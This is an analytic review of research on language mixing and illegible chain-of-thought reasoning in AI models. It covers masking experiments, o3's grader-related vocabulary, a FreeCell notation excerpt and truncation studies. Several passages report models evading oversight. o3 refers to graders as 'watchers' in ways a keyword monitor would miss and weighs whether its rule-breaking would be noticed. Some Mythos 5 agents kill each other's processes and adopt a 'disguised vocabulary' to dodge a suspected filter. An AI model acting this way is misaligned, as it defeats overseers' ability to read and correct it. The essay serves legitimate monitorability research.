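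Given the same problems in English, the model reasoned almost entirely in English and got 92.6% right, slightly more than with mixed reasoning on the Chinese versions. English words helped when the model was otherwise reasoning in Chinese, but these results don't suggest that mixing beats reasoning in English alone. The 5.6-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a developer would lose by requiring readable English reasoning.

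The result also depended on the questions. On 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the Chinese-only mask improved accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that the model is better at these problems in Chinese, presumably because its training data included many like them in Chinese, but it still switches to English by default.

### Which switches help

If some switches help and others hurt, a model might do better with a guide to when to switch. Li and colleagues built a classifier, called a probe, for this purpose. To get labelled examples, they blocked a switch at the token where the model had changed languages, then let the model finish. They also forced switches at points where the model could easily have continued in either language. They labelled a switch beneficial if the answer was right only with it, harmful if the answer was right only without it, and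 neutral if it made no difference.

Of the 2,670 switches labelled on the college entrance problems, 76% were neutral, meaning they didn't affect whether the answer was right, while 14% were beneficial and 10% harmful. Some of the beneficial and harmful switches may have changed the result by chance, because changing one word early in a long solution can change the rest of it, whatever language the word is in. Knowing how often swapping a Chinese word for a Chinese synonym changes the result would help rule this out, but the study doesn't report this.

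The probe is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations at each point where the model could switch languages. While the model writes, the probe blocks switches it predicts will be harmful and forces those it predicts will help. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the college entrance problems over five random splits of the data.

These gains are weak evidence. Each test split of the college entrance set contained about 24 problems, so one problem changes the score by about 4 points, more than the whole gain. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions, with +1 for a correct decision on a switch that mattered and −1 for a damaging one. On the college entrance problems, the average was 0.00014 with a standard deviation of 0.0040, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average on MATH500 was more clearly above zero (0.0056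 ± 0.0029), but the main evidence that mixing is a "deliberate strategy" is the masking experiment.

### Forcing a script

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and 18 subjects, and on logic puzzles in six languages and at seven levels of difficulty. Each character in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the model has to work out who is which from what they say. The puzzles get harder as the number of characters rises from two to eight.

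To measure mixing, they identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$H=-\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of lines in language $\ell$. The entropy is zero if everything is in one language and rises as the shares become more even. Entropy mostly rose with the difficulty of the question. For the largest distilled R1 model, it went from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. Mixing was more common in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and it was rarest when the question was in English or Chinese.

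Wang and colleagues' measure differs from the one Li and colleagues used. It counts whole lines, so it will tend to miss a single English word in a Chinese sentence, which was the most common kind of switch in Li and colleagues' study. It also averages the languages' shares over many chains of thought before calculating the entropy, so a model that reasons entirely in Hindi half the time and entirely in English the other half gets the same score as one that alternates between them within every solution.

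They then masked the reasoning by script, but not the final answer. Masking by language is hard because languages such as English and French share many tokens, but different scripts have separate characters. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three distilled R1 models. "Latin" covers English and every other language written in the Latin alphabet, and "Han" means Chinese characters.

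| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Own script only | Latin only | Han only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

For Hindi, the choice of script made a difference of 54 points. Models restricted to the Hindi script solved almost nothing, while models restricted to the Latin script did much better than they did with no restriction. Part of that gain may come from reaching an answer more often. Without a restriction, the largest model failed to reach an answer on about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, and those attempts counted as wrong.

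Confining the distilled R1 models to the script of the language they were answering in lowered their scores by at most a point in English, French and Chinese. This suggests that masking itself does little damage when a model would rarely use the barred tokens anyway. QwQ-32B-Preview lost 5.6 points when held to Chinese, but it mixed languages far more than the distilled R1 models do, so the mask interfered with it more often.

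Allowing both Latin and Han usually gave no advantage over Latin alone. In Japanese, for example, the models solved 45% of the puzzles with both and 53% with Latin only. If the benefit came from combining languages, we would expect the models to do better with both. The one exception was on the Arabic puzzles, where the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% when it could use Arabic and Chinese, compared with 35% unmasked and at most 49% in any single script. The study doesn't explain this, and the other two models showed nothing similar.

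Wang and colleagues also used the "logit lens", which reads off the token a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. On Hindi puzzles, the largest model's intermediate layers mostly favoured Latin-script tokens, with Hindi script appearing only in the last layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both internally and in the written reasoning. This fits the idea that the model switches to English because it already does much of its processing in something close to English. On this account, language mixing reflects the model's habits and is not evidence of a new code.

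### Mixed answers to logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) had already reached the opposite conclusion about language mixing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, rewarding it for the right format and the right answer. Chinese words began to appear in its reasoning, although the puzzles were in English. Responses containing certain foreign words generally earned lower rewards than those without them, and Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and that developers should penalise it.

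Difficulty could produce this pattern even if mixing did nothing. The training puzzles had between three and seven characters, and Wang and colleagues found more mixing on harder puzzles of this kind. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy puzzles and 50% of hard ones whether or not it mixes, and that it mixes on 10% of the easy puzzles and 40% of the hard ones. With 100 puzzles of each kind:

| | Easy | Hard | Total solved |
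|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Unmixed | 81 of 90 | 30 of 60 | 111 of 150 (74%) |

Mixed answers do 16 points worse, although mixing has no effect. Comparing mixed and unmixed answers to the same puzzle would remove most of this problem, but not all of it, because a model may also switch languages when a particular attempt is going badly.

Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "recheck" also scored lower, which they attribute to the model using the word when it was unsure of its answer. This correlation doesn't justify penalising rechecking in training. Chinese words could likewise be a symptom of difficulty. They also speculate that some Chinese tokens may put the model into internal states that help it reason, which would be a reason against a penalty.

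### Asking a model to think in the user's language

A gentler way to control the reasoning language is to start the model off in it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this on XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 maths and science questions in 11 languages. They first told the models which language to think in. The models often ignored this, and when told to think in French, the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 nearly always thought in English. They then used a prefill, starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in the target language that announced it would think in that language, and letting the model continue from there.

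The prefill worked, but accuracy usually fell. The table shows averages over the 11 languages for the two largest models. "Match" is the percentage of chains of thought in the requested language. AIME is the American maths competition mentioned earlier, GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MGSM contains school maths problems.

| Model and test | Match, told only | Match, prefilled | Accuracy, told only | Accuracy, prefilled |
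|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Distilled R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Distilled R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

These averages probably understate how much accuracy falls when a chain of thought changes language. On AIME, the prefill changed the language of only about half of the distilled R1's chains. If the whole 8.5-point loss came from that half, accuracy there fell by about 16 points. The school maths results fit this, since the distilled R1 already followed the instruction 94% of the time and the prefill could change the language of few chains.

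Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 on 100 or 250 worked maths solutions, machine-translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. A hundred examples raised the language match to nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu and about 80% in Japanese, but accuracy fell on all the tests. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly and stayed far below that of the original model. The model quickly learned which language to write in, but a few hundred examples didn't teach it to reason well in that language.

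### Why the results clash

Most of these results make sense if accuracy depends on how well the model reasons in the language it has to use. Accuracy fell when the prefills in XReasoning moved models away from English, and rose when the Latin mask moved models towards English on Hindi puzzles. In both studies, models did better when reasoning in English, even when the question was in another language. How well a model reasons in a language also depends on the task, which is why holding QwQ-32B-Preview to Chinese hurt it on MATH500 but helped it on the Chinese college entrance problems.

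A low score in a weak language could also come from misreading the question. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) tests for this by keeping the question in English and using a prefill to change only the language of the reasoning. Accuracy could still fall substantially, so comprehension isn't the whole problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also kept the content of the reasoning the same, by translating Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English and giving it to the model. The model usually answered more accurately with the translation than with the original. Translation may have corrected some errors, but the model does seem to make better use of the same argument when it reads it in English.

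In the logic-puzzle correlation, difficulty probably causes both the language mixing and the mistakes. Nobody constrained the model's language there, so the strength of a target language isn't a factor. The correlation shouldn't count against the experiments that did intervene.

This leaves the 5.6-point loss on MATH500 as the best evidence that mixing itself can be useful. Li et al. and Wang et al. both cite DeepSeek's ablation in support, but the loss in that experiment was slight and appeared only on code. Even on MATH500, the model did at least as well in plain English.

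### Decoding cost and training tax

The loss from constraining a finished model is a decoding cost, and it differs from the performance tax. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a model trained and run without a constraint, $A_{\text{mask}}$ the accuracy of the same model under a mask, and $A_{\text{pen}}$ the accuracy of an otherwise identical model trained under a language penalty. Then

$$\underbrace{A-A_{\text{mask}}}_{\text{decoding cost}}=\underbrace{(A-A_{\text{pen}})}_{\text{performance tax}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{pen}}-A_{\text{mask}})}_{\text{gain from adapting}}$$

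The last term is what the model gains from learning to work within the constraint, and it is probably positive in most cases. A masked model has practised writing "undefined" and continuing from there, but the mask makes it continue from a Chinese phrase it has rarely used. A model trained under a penalty can practise with that phrase. It can also learn to avoid the situation, as in the earlier example, by choosing method B whenever method A would lead it to an English word. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may in itself lower performance.

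Cutting illegible passages out of a trained model's reasoning raises the same difficulty, because the experiment removes something and also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. This also happened in the loan-approval test, where a model did worse without its reasoning partly because it had never had to answer that way.

If adapting helps, a model trained to keep to Chinese would lose less than 5.6 points on MATH500. Training can recover much of the lost accuracy. A second round recovered most of what the larger M-Thinker had lost, and the Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned on about 43,000 worked solutions showed almost no loss of accuracy. By comparison, 250 translated examples are very few. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues that controlling the language at answer time works only if the model can already sustain reasoning in that language, because a prompt makes existing behaviour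 more likely but cannot teach a new skill.

The performance lost by masking a trained model's output to one language is not a guaranteed upper limit on the performance lost by training with a language penalty. A penalty, unlike a mask applied after training, can disrupt the training itself, for example by suppressing mixed-language attempts too early. In principle, the best Chinese-only model should be at least as good as the masked one, which is itself Chinese-only, but a real training run may not find it.

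The gains from masking don't carry over to training either. Forcing the Latin script on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 24 points, but rewarding Latin-script reasoning on such puzzles during training might help much less. A model rewarded only for correct answers might drift into English, as Llama did from Ukrainian, and get much of the same gain without any language reward.

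## Strange language observed in frontier models

Researchers can use masks and prefills to test mixing between human languages, but the strangest text comes from leading commercial models. Outsiders can't retrain these models and rarely see their raw reasoning, so most of the evidence about them is observational. Developers publish excerpts and counts, and outside readers compare the available material.

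### o3's vocabulary

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo received limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The Decoder reported at the time that the researchers found non-standard terminology in it. They picked out the oddest words by comparing how often each word occurred in the reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. The odd words were also more frequent on the GPQA science questions than in the scheming tests, so the model doesn't use them only when it has something to hide.

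In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced some of this vocabulary back through training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They looked at checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on. As training went on, it used these words more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario it was working on, such as whoever might be grading or monitoring it. The sentences look normal, so finding these meanings took extensive manual review, and a monitor that searched only for words like "grader" would have missed them.

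GPT-5 seems to use the word "Redwood" in a similarly unusual way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly attributed it to other groups, such as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that the model may not be mistaken about who wrote the test, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything connected with safety or testing. "Redwood" came up more often than "OpenAI" across the five test scenarios they studied.

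These words probably carry meaning for the model. They have fairly consistent referents, and the reasoning around them sometimes matches what the model does. For example, it searched its environment for the grader that it assumed was there. But nothing here suggests that the model would think any worse if it had to use the ordinary English word "grader" instead of "watchers".

### Where the repetition came from

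"Disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", by contrast, tend to appear in degenerate passages where the model repeats itself. One of the researchers on the project found that the reasoning of checkpoints from before safety training didn't have the same extreme repetition. The researcher had at first blamed the same reinforcement learning that produced "watchers".

Reinforcement learning for capability seems to have produced some of the odd vocabulary, in mostly meaningful sentences, and the long loops seem to have come later. In an excerpt from a late checkpoint, the model considers whether anyone will notice that it ran code against its instructions, and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The word "vantage" is out of place, but the sentence is easy to follow. Another excerpt from the same checkpoint contains the aside "(makes illusions)", which is harder to explain.

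OpenAI's safety training acts directly on the chain of thought. Its deliberative alignment method teaches the model to reason about a written safety policy before it acts, partly by imitating examples. This clearly changed what o3 wrote. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, the share of samples with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model. The training may well have disturbed the model's wording too.

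If this account is right, training for correct answers didn't select the loops, so they are unlikely to be a private language, and penalising them should reduce task performance only slightly. This argument doesn't apply to "watchers" and "scoreboard", which spread while the model was being rewarded for capability. These words might have helped the model, or they might just have happened to appear in successful attempts.

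I put only moderate weight on the account because it depends on reading transcripts, and no one has published a count of loops at each stage.

The released model also went through other changes after those checkpoints. Still, this is a warning that training applied to a chain of thought doesn't automatically make it easier to read.

### Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the most detailed account by another developer of strange language. The two are the same underlying model, released in June 2026 with different safeguards. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the model's reinforcement learning. Older Claude models summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts.

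The most notable finding was that, during long attempts in a few training environments, the model's reasoning became illegible, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most episodes with long reasoning, the reasoning began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

The published excerpt, which Anthropic calls extreme, looks like noise at first. It is a dense block of card symbols, arrows, skulls and capital letters, with hyphens where the spaces should be. But the notation fits FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the player moves cards between eight columns and can park single cards in a few storage cells. A reader who knows the game can recover quite a lot:

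| Notation | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| K♣→t2 | Move the king of clubs to column 2 |
| {6♠}+2 | The six of spades is in a cell and two cells are empty |
| {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | These three cards fill the cells |
| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts needs a cell, but none is free |
| J♥→Q♠-⟸-J♦-celled | Moving the jack of hearts onto the queen of spades requires putting the jack of diamonds in a cell first |
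| 💀 | Dead end |

The model's bookkeeping is consistent. The second and third rows both imply three cells, one fewer than in the usual game. FreeCell lets a player move one more card at a time than there are empty cells, and the model writes a limit of 4 at one point and 1 when the cells are full. When it moves one card onto another, it also follows the rule of alternating colours in descending order.

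We can follow part of the reasoning. With the six of spades, nine of hearts and four of clubs in the cells, the model considers removing cards from column 6. It can move the nine of diamonds and eight of spades onto the ten of clubs, but there is no place for the eight of hearts. The model writes "verdammt" (German for "damn") and tries column 6 before column 2. The eight of hearts now takes the last cell, which leaves no place for the jack of diamonds, and the model writes three skulls and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH".

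Other parts of the excerpt are unclear. "Chunk" evidently means a run of cards that move together, but the excerpt doesn't show which cards. The labels "(ii)" and "(iv)" seem to refer to cases in an earlier passage that Anthropic left out. Readers also can't check the model's claims about dead ends without the card layout. Some of the text is therefore hard to read because context is missing, and a FreeCell player with the full transcript would understand much more of it than a general reader.

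### What the excerpt suggests about usefulness

The lists of occupied cells seem necessary to the reasoning, because they record intermediate results that the model later uses, like the partial products in a long multiplication. The skulls might help by marking abandoned branches, or they might no longer serve a purpose. Replacing spaces with hyphens saves no characters and probably uses more tokens, because a common word and the space before it are usually a single token.

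The model's use of this notation doesn't show that the notation is necessary. The central step could be written as "Cells: 6♠, 9♥, 4♣, so full. 8♥ needs a cell. Dead end.", which is readable and not much longer. A language penalty might therefore reduce performance very little here, provided the model learned to write this way without losing track of the game. The result would also depend on how the penalty was designed. A reward that counts words in the target language would catch "verdammt" but miss most of the other strange language, while a legibility grader unfamiliar with FreeCell might mark down a sensible shorthand.

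The timing of the drift is also ambiguous. The model may develop a shorthand as it works on a problem, as a mathematician introduces symbols, or each odd phrase may make the next more likely because the model continues in the style of what it has just written. Longer episodes are probably also harder, so we would expect strange text to accompany failure even if it did no harm, as in the logic-puzzle example. Comparing success rates for readable and unreadable attempts at the same deal would help a little, but Anthropic doesn't report them in its account of the puzzle.

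Anthropic found that the model typically returns to more normal language shortly before it calls a tool or replies to a person. We would expect this if the model writes plainly only where training rewards it. A malformed tool call fails, and a garbled reply is likely to score poorly, but nothing in ordinary outcome-based training corrects a garbled thought. The switch also shows that the model can still write normally, though not whether it could have done the preceding search in normal language.

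Anthropic also ran about 2,900 test sessions in which one model probed Mythos 5 and another scored the transcripts, and found that illegible thinking was "clearly elevated" compared with three other Claude models. In one session, while investigating files that seemed to show tampering, Mythos 5 wrote 证明 ("prove") in the middle of an English phrase. A bilingual reader would have little trouble with this, as with DeepSeek V3.2's Chinese insertions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, despite its denser text, was generally weaker than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

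In one incident, however, some copies of the model changed their wording on purpose. Anthropic had set several agents to work on maths problems, and some that accidentally shared files and a working directory began killing each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was reading their thoughts and stopping them, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". The card notation, by contrast, developed without any sign that the model was hiding something. The incident shows that a capable model may change its words when it believes that something is reading them.

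### Whether later models became easier to read

Reports on Claude models since Mythos 5 have been mixed. Anthropic saw "some increase in illegible thinking" in Claude Sonnet 5, mostly highly compressed reasoning rather than fully inscrutable text, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5, so strange language doesn't seem to be limited to the strongest models.

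Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, was more encouraging. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training and did not see the drift into dense notation. The closest cases were single foreign-script tokens in otherwise coherent reasoning. But Opus 5 still produced more illegible thinking than Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, in the separate test sessions, and internal users reported occasional "glitchy" passages that often switched language for a while. In September, Anthropic reported less illegible thinking in Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1, than in Mythos 5.

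Anthropic gives no reason for the improvement in Opus 5, and neither training review mentions a language penalty. Other changes could explain the improvement. For instance, if Anthropic had dropped the card puzzle from training, the most extreme examples would have disappeared.

There is one hint of a trade-off between legibility and other improvements. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to check its assessment of Mythos 5 against internal discussions. Mythos Preview wrote that staff had expected some of the regressions as side effects of decisions made to improve Mythos 5 in other ways. It had earlier listed legibility among the regressions, but it didn't identify which ones staff had expected, so legibility may or may not have been one of them.

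OpenAI's models have not clearly improved. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain words such as "marinade" and "illusions". In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, Apollo reported that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but they were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in repetitive loops. This increase in language mixing doesn't show whether o3's other habits became more or less common.

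In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI argued that reading a model's reasoning to probe its goals works only if developers don't put optimisation pressure on that reasoning. A language penalty would apply such pressure. Neither the announcement nor the later post on o3's vocabulary mentions using one.

### Comparing developers

Some readers think the comparison between companies already shows that keeping a model's reasoning in human language reduces its performance only slightly. Claude models are among the most capable in the world, and most of their reasoning is close to ordinary English. The same seems to be true of Gemini, Grok, Qwen and others, several of which are more capable than o3. On this view, o3 is the outlier. If its language gave it a large advantage, we would expect other companies' models to have developed similar language or fallen behind.

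This is good evidence that readable reasoning is compatible with high performance. It is much weaker evidence about how much performance a model loses by reasoning readably, because we never see the same model trained both ways. Suppose one developer's model could score 90 on a test but scores 82 because it was trained to reason readably, while a rival's model, trained without that constraint, scores 78. The readable model still wins despite losing 8 points. Better data or more computing power could hide such a loss, and companies disclose little about either.

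Critics also doubt that Claude's reasoning became readable on its own. A contributor to the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was much more readable than that of o1, o3's predecessor, and suggests that Anthropic may have fine-tuned its models on legible reasoning. Later Claude models could inherit the style by learning from the reasoning of earlier ones. Anthropic has also disclosed that graders accidentally saw some Claude models' reasoning during training, which could have pushed that reasoning towards ordinary prose.

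If hidden training pressure made Claude readable, Claude isn't evidence that models stay readable by default. But it would be an example of a highly capable model that developers had, in effect, trained to write plainly, which is a mildly encouraging sign that such training doesn't sacrifice much capability. If there was no such pressure, Claude shows that drift isn't inevitable, but we learn little about how much capability a model prone to drift would lose if developers prevented it.

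No model could count against the critics' theory if strange reasoning is evidence that models drift by default and readable reasoning only shows that the developer must have intervened. To avoid this, the critics would need to say in advance which known training methods should produce readable text. That is difficult because safety training on the chain of thought seems to have made the repetition in the o3 checkpoints worse.

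There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. OpenAI's later models may have picked up o3's vocabulary by training on its reasoning, so GPT-5's use of "illusions" may not have arisen independently. Outsiders also sometimes compare raw reasoning with summaries, which naturally read better. The text that Anthropic returns to customers from Claude 4 models can be a summary of the reasoning, and contributors to the same discussion were unsure how often this still happened with later versions.

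Comparing two models from one company removes some of these differences. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many of Anthropic's evaluations and beats it on some, without the dense notation, so the notation is unlikely to be essential to performance at this level. Opus 5 is substantially worse at exploiting software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically for cybersecurity, so plainer reasoning need not be the cause. Because the two models also differ in training, plainer reasoning could still lower scores by a few points while other improvements hide the loss.

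## Removing or rewriting the strange text

Excerpts from frontier models show what strange reasoning looks like, but not how well the model would have done without it. With open models, researchers can test this by cutting text from a finished model's reasoning, or by training a new model on edited reasoning, and checking whether the answers get worse. So far, they have cut strange text in the first kind of experiment and trained mostly on readable text in the second, so neither has settled whether strange text is useful.

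### Grading fourteen models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose tested 14 models on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, removing the answer choices to make the questions harder. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

The legibility grader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored each chain of thought in chunks of about 5,000 characters. Scores start at 1 for clear text. Text scoring 3 is somewhat condensed, and text scoring above 5 is hard to follow. In R1's reasoning about a chemistry problem, for example, a passage that scored 5 has a stray name in a sentence that otherwise makes sense ("the benz Sibelius would have lost the D"). A passage that scored 8 is mostly unrelated words but contains the answer.

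Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, but always returned to legible text afterwards. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegibly, which led Jose to attribute the problem to reinforcement learning. Chains of thought usually began legibly and became less legible as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for their greater length.

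### Cutting the reasoning short

To test whether QwQ was using its illegible text, Jose cut off each chain of thought where chunks began to score 6 or more. He then prefilled QwQ with the remaining text, ended the reasoning there and made it answer immediately. If the legible part had contained all the useful reasoning, the answers should have been about as good as before.

They were much worse. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* gives a 53% reduction in accuracy, whereas Jose's post about the work gives a 36% increase in incorrect answers. These can describe the same result if both are relative changes. Let $a$ be the original accuracy and count every answer as right or wrong. The right answers lost must equal the wrong answers gained:

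$$0.53\,a=0.36\,(1-a)\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx 0.40$$

Accuracy would then have fallen from about 40% to 19%, and wrong answers would have risen from about 60% to 81%. An original accuracy of 40% is plausible, because R1 scored about that on the same kind of test. If the 36% meant percentage points, QwQ's original accuracy would have been 68%, which seems too high. This is only a reconstruction, and Jose's code also has a "partially correct" grade, which would change the numbers somewhat.

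Either way the drop is large, and Jose concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model. A commenter under the post objected that the cut removes everything after the first bad chunk, including any sensible reasoning that follows. Suppose the chunks of one chain score 1, 2, 3, 6, 3, 7, 2 and 2 for illegibility. The model keeps the first three and loses the other five, including three legible ones. If it reached the answer in the seventh chunk, it will do worse without that chunk even if the strange words didn't help.

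We would expect cutting a chain of thought short to lower accuracy even if it contained no strange text. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), five open models received the first part of a chain of thought, cut at various points. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and another exam rose consistently with the share of the reasoning supplied, mainly because of its relevant content. Jose's experiment had no comparison with legible chains cut at the same points, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from losing strange text and how much from stopping early.

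Jose replied with a rerun using chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000, which gave similar results. This makes it less likely that the drop came from removing legible text that shared a chunk with gibberish. But the rerun still removes the sensible text after the cut, and it might remove more of it, since a short burst of nonsense that a long chunk would have diluted can now trigger the cut.

The commenter suggested having another model delete only the nonsensical words, and predicted that this would do little harm. Jose doubted that current models could do it. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one such passage, it only reported being confused. An editing model might also delete words such as o3's "watchers", which look like noise but carry meaning.

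### An unfamiliar situation

Cutting also puts the model in a situation that is rare in training, where its reasoning is broken off and it must answer. Jose demanded an immediate answer because QwQ, when allowed to continue, very often wrote at least as much reasoning again.

In an exploratory test at Anthropic, asking a Claude model to divide its reasoning into blocks, with no change to the content, lowered its accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 7%. Since a change of layout alone can lower accuracy, some of the loss in Jose's experiment probably has nothing to do with the missing text.

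In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) deleted the second half of the reasoning of four open models and asked them whether anyone had modified it. Although the instructions warned of this possibility, the models mostly did no better than chance on two of the three benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that they answer badly because they suspect tampering. The result is weaker evidence against the more general problem that unfamiliar input can make a model perform worse, because this can happen even when the model can't report that anything is wrong.

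### Many attempts at the same question

Jose's other experiment didn't edit the reasoning. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose calculated the correlation between how legible an attempt was and whether its answer was right. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the confounding by difficulty that affected the logic-puzzle study.

The average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero ($r=0.061$). At an accuracy of 40%, a one-standard-deviation change in legibility goes with a change of about 3 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. With 100 attempts per question, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.1 in either direction, so the spread needn't mean that illegible reasoning helps on some questions and hurts on others.

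Jose inferred that illegible reasoning is not generally better than legible reasoning, and so expected that making reasoning legible would reduce performance only slightly. The data fit this inference, but an attempt may become illegible because it is going badly. If the strange text then helped some of those attempts succeed, the two effects could cancel and leave a correlation near zero. Errors in the legibility scores would also weaken the measured correlation, but only very large errors could hide a strong one. Even if only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected true legibility, the corrected correlation would be about 0.12.

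Another commenter on Jose's post gave QwQ complete chains of thought and sampled several answers from each. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared after controlling for the length of the reasoning. Longer chains are both less legible and more likely to contain the finished solution, so the initial result is not good evidence for a useful private language.

### Failed replications

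The R1 results have held up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the rerun with a different host that roughly halved R1's average illegibility, no example scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. (Jose's saved data gave 20.3% when nostalgebraist recalculated this figure, which is still far from zero.)

Accuracy went up as the gibberish disappeared. Both runs used 100 questions with three attempts at each:

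| Host | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targon, Jose's data | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita, the rerun | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The 4-point gain in correct answers could be chance, but the 11-point fall in incorrect ones is harder to explain by chance. On the questions where Jose's R1 had averaged at least 7 for illegibility, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the questions on which one run went worst tend to be ones where it was also unlucky, and another run with the same host might also have looked better.

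The apparent serving fault undermines Jose's comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3. It doesn't directly affect the truncation experiment, which used QwQ. Jose thought the QwQ results were less sensitive to the choice of host, but wasn't confident about this.

In April 2026, a researcher writing as lbernick reported a second failed attempt to reproduce R1's gibberish in *What counts as illegible reasoning?*. When lbernick had GPT-4o regrade Jose's original R1 transcripts, it gave much the same scores as before, so a change in the grader wasn't responsible. lbernick did reproduce the QwQ result, with GPT-4o scoring QwQ's reasoning as at least as illegible as in Jose's data.

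### What the grader was measuring

A high score from GPT-4o doesn't necessarily mean the text is gibberish. When lbernick gave several other grader models the same QwQ responses and instructions, they disagreed significantly with GPT-4o and with one another.

Some of the high illegibility scores seem to reflect ordinary Chinese. QwQ often switches to Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and responses with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high score. Language switching also came up more often in GPT-4o's explanations of high scores. But when lbernick had a smaller model translate a random sample of the foreign passages, that model rated almost all of them coherent in context. Since this rating also comes from a language model, it would be good to have bilingual people check it.

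QwQ responses with many hesitant phrases, such as "Wait maybe I messed up", also tended to score as less legible. A person can follow reasoning that changes course, even if it is tedious to read. Jose had separately received feedback that the grader was penalising reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

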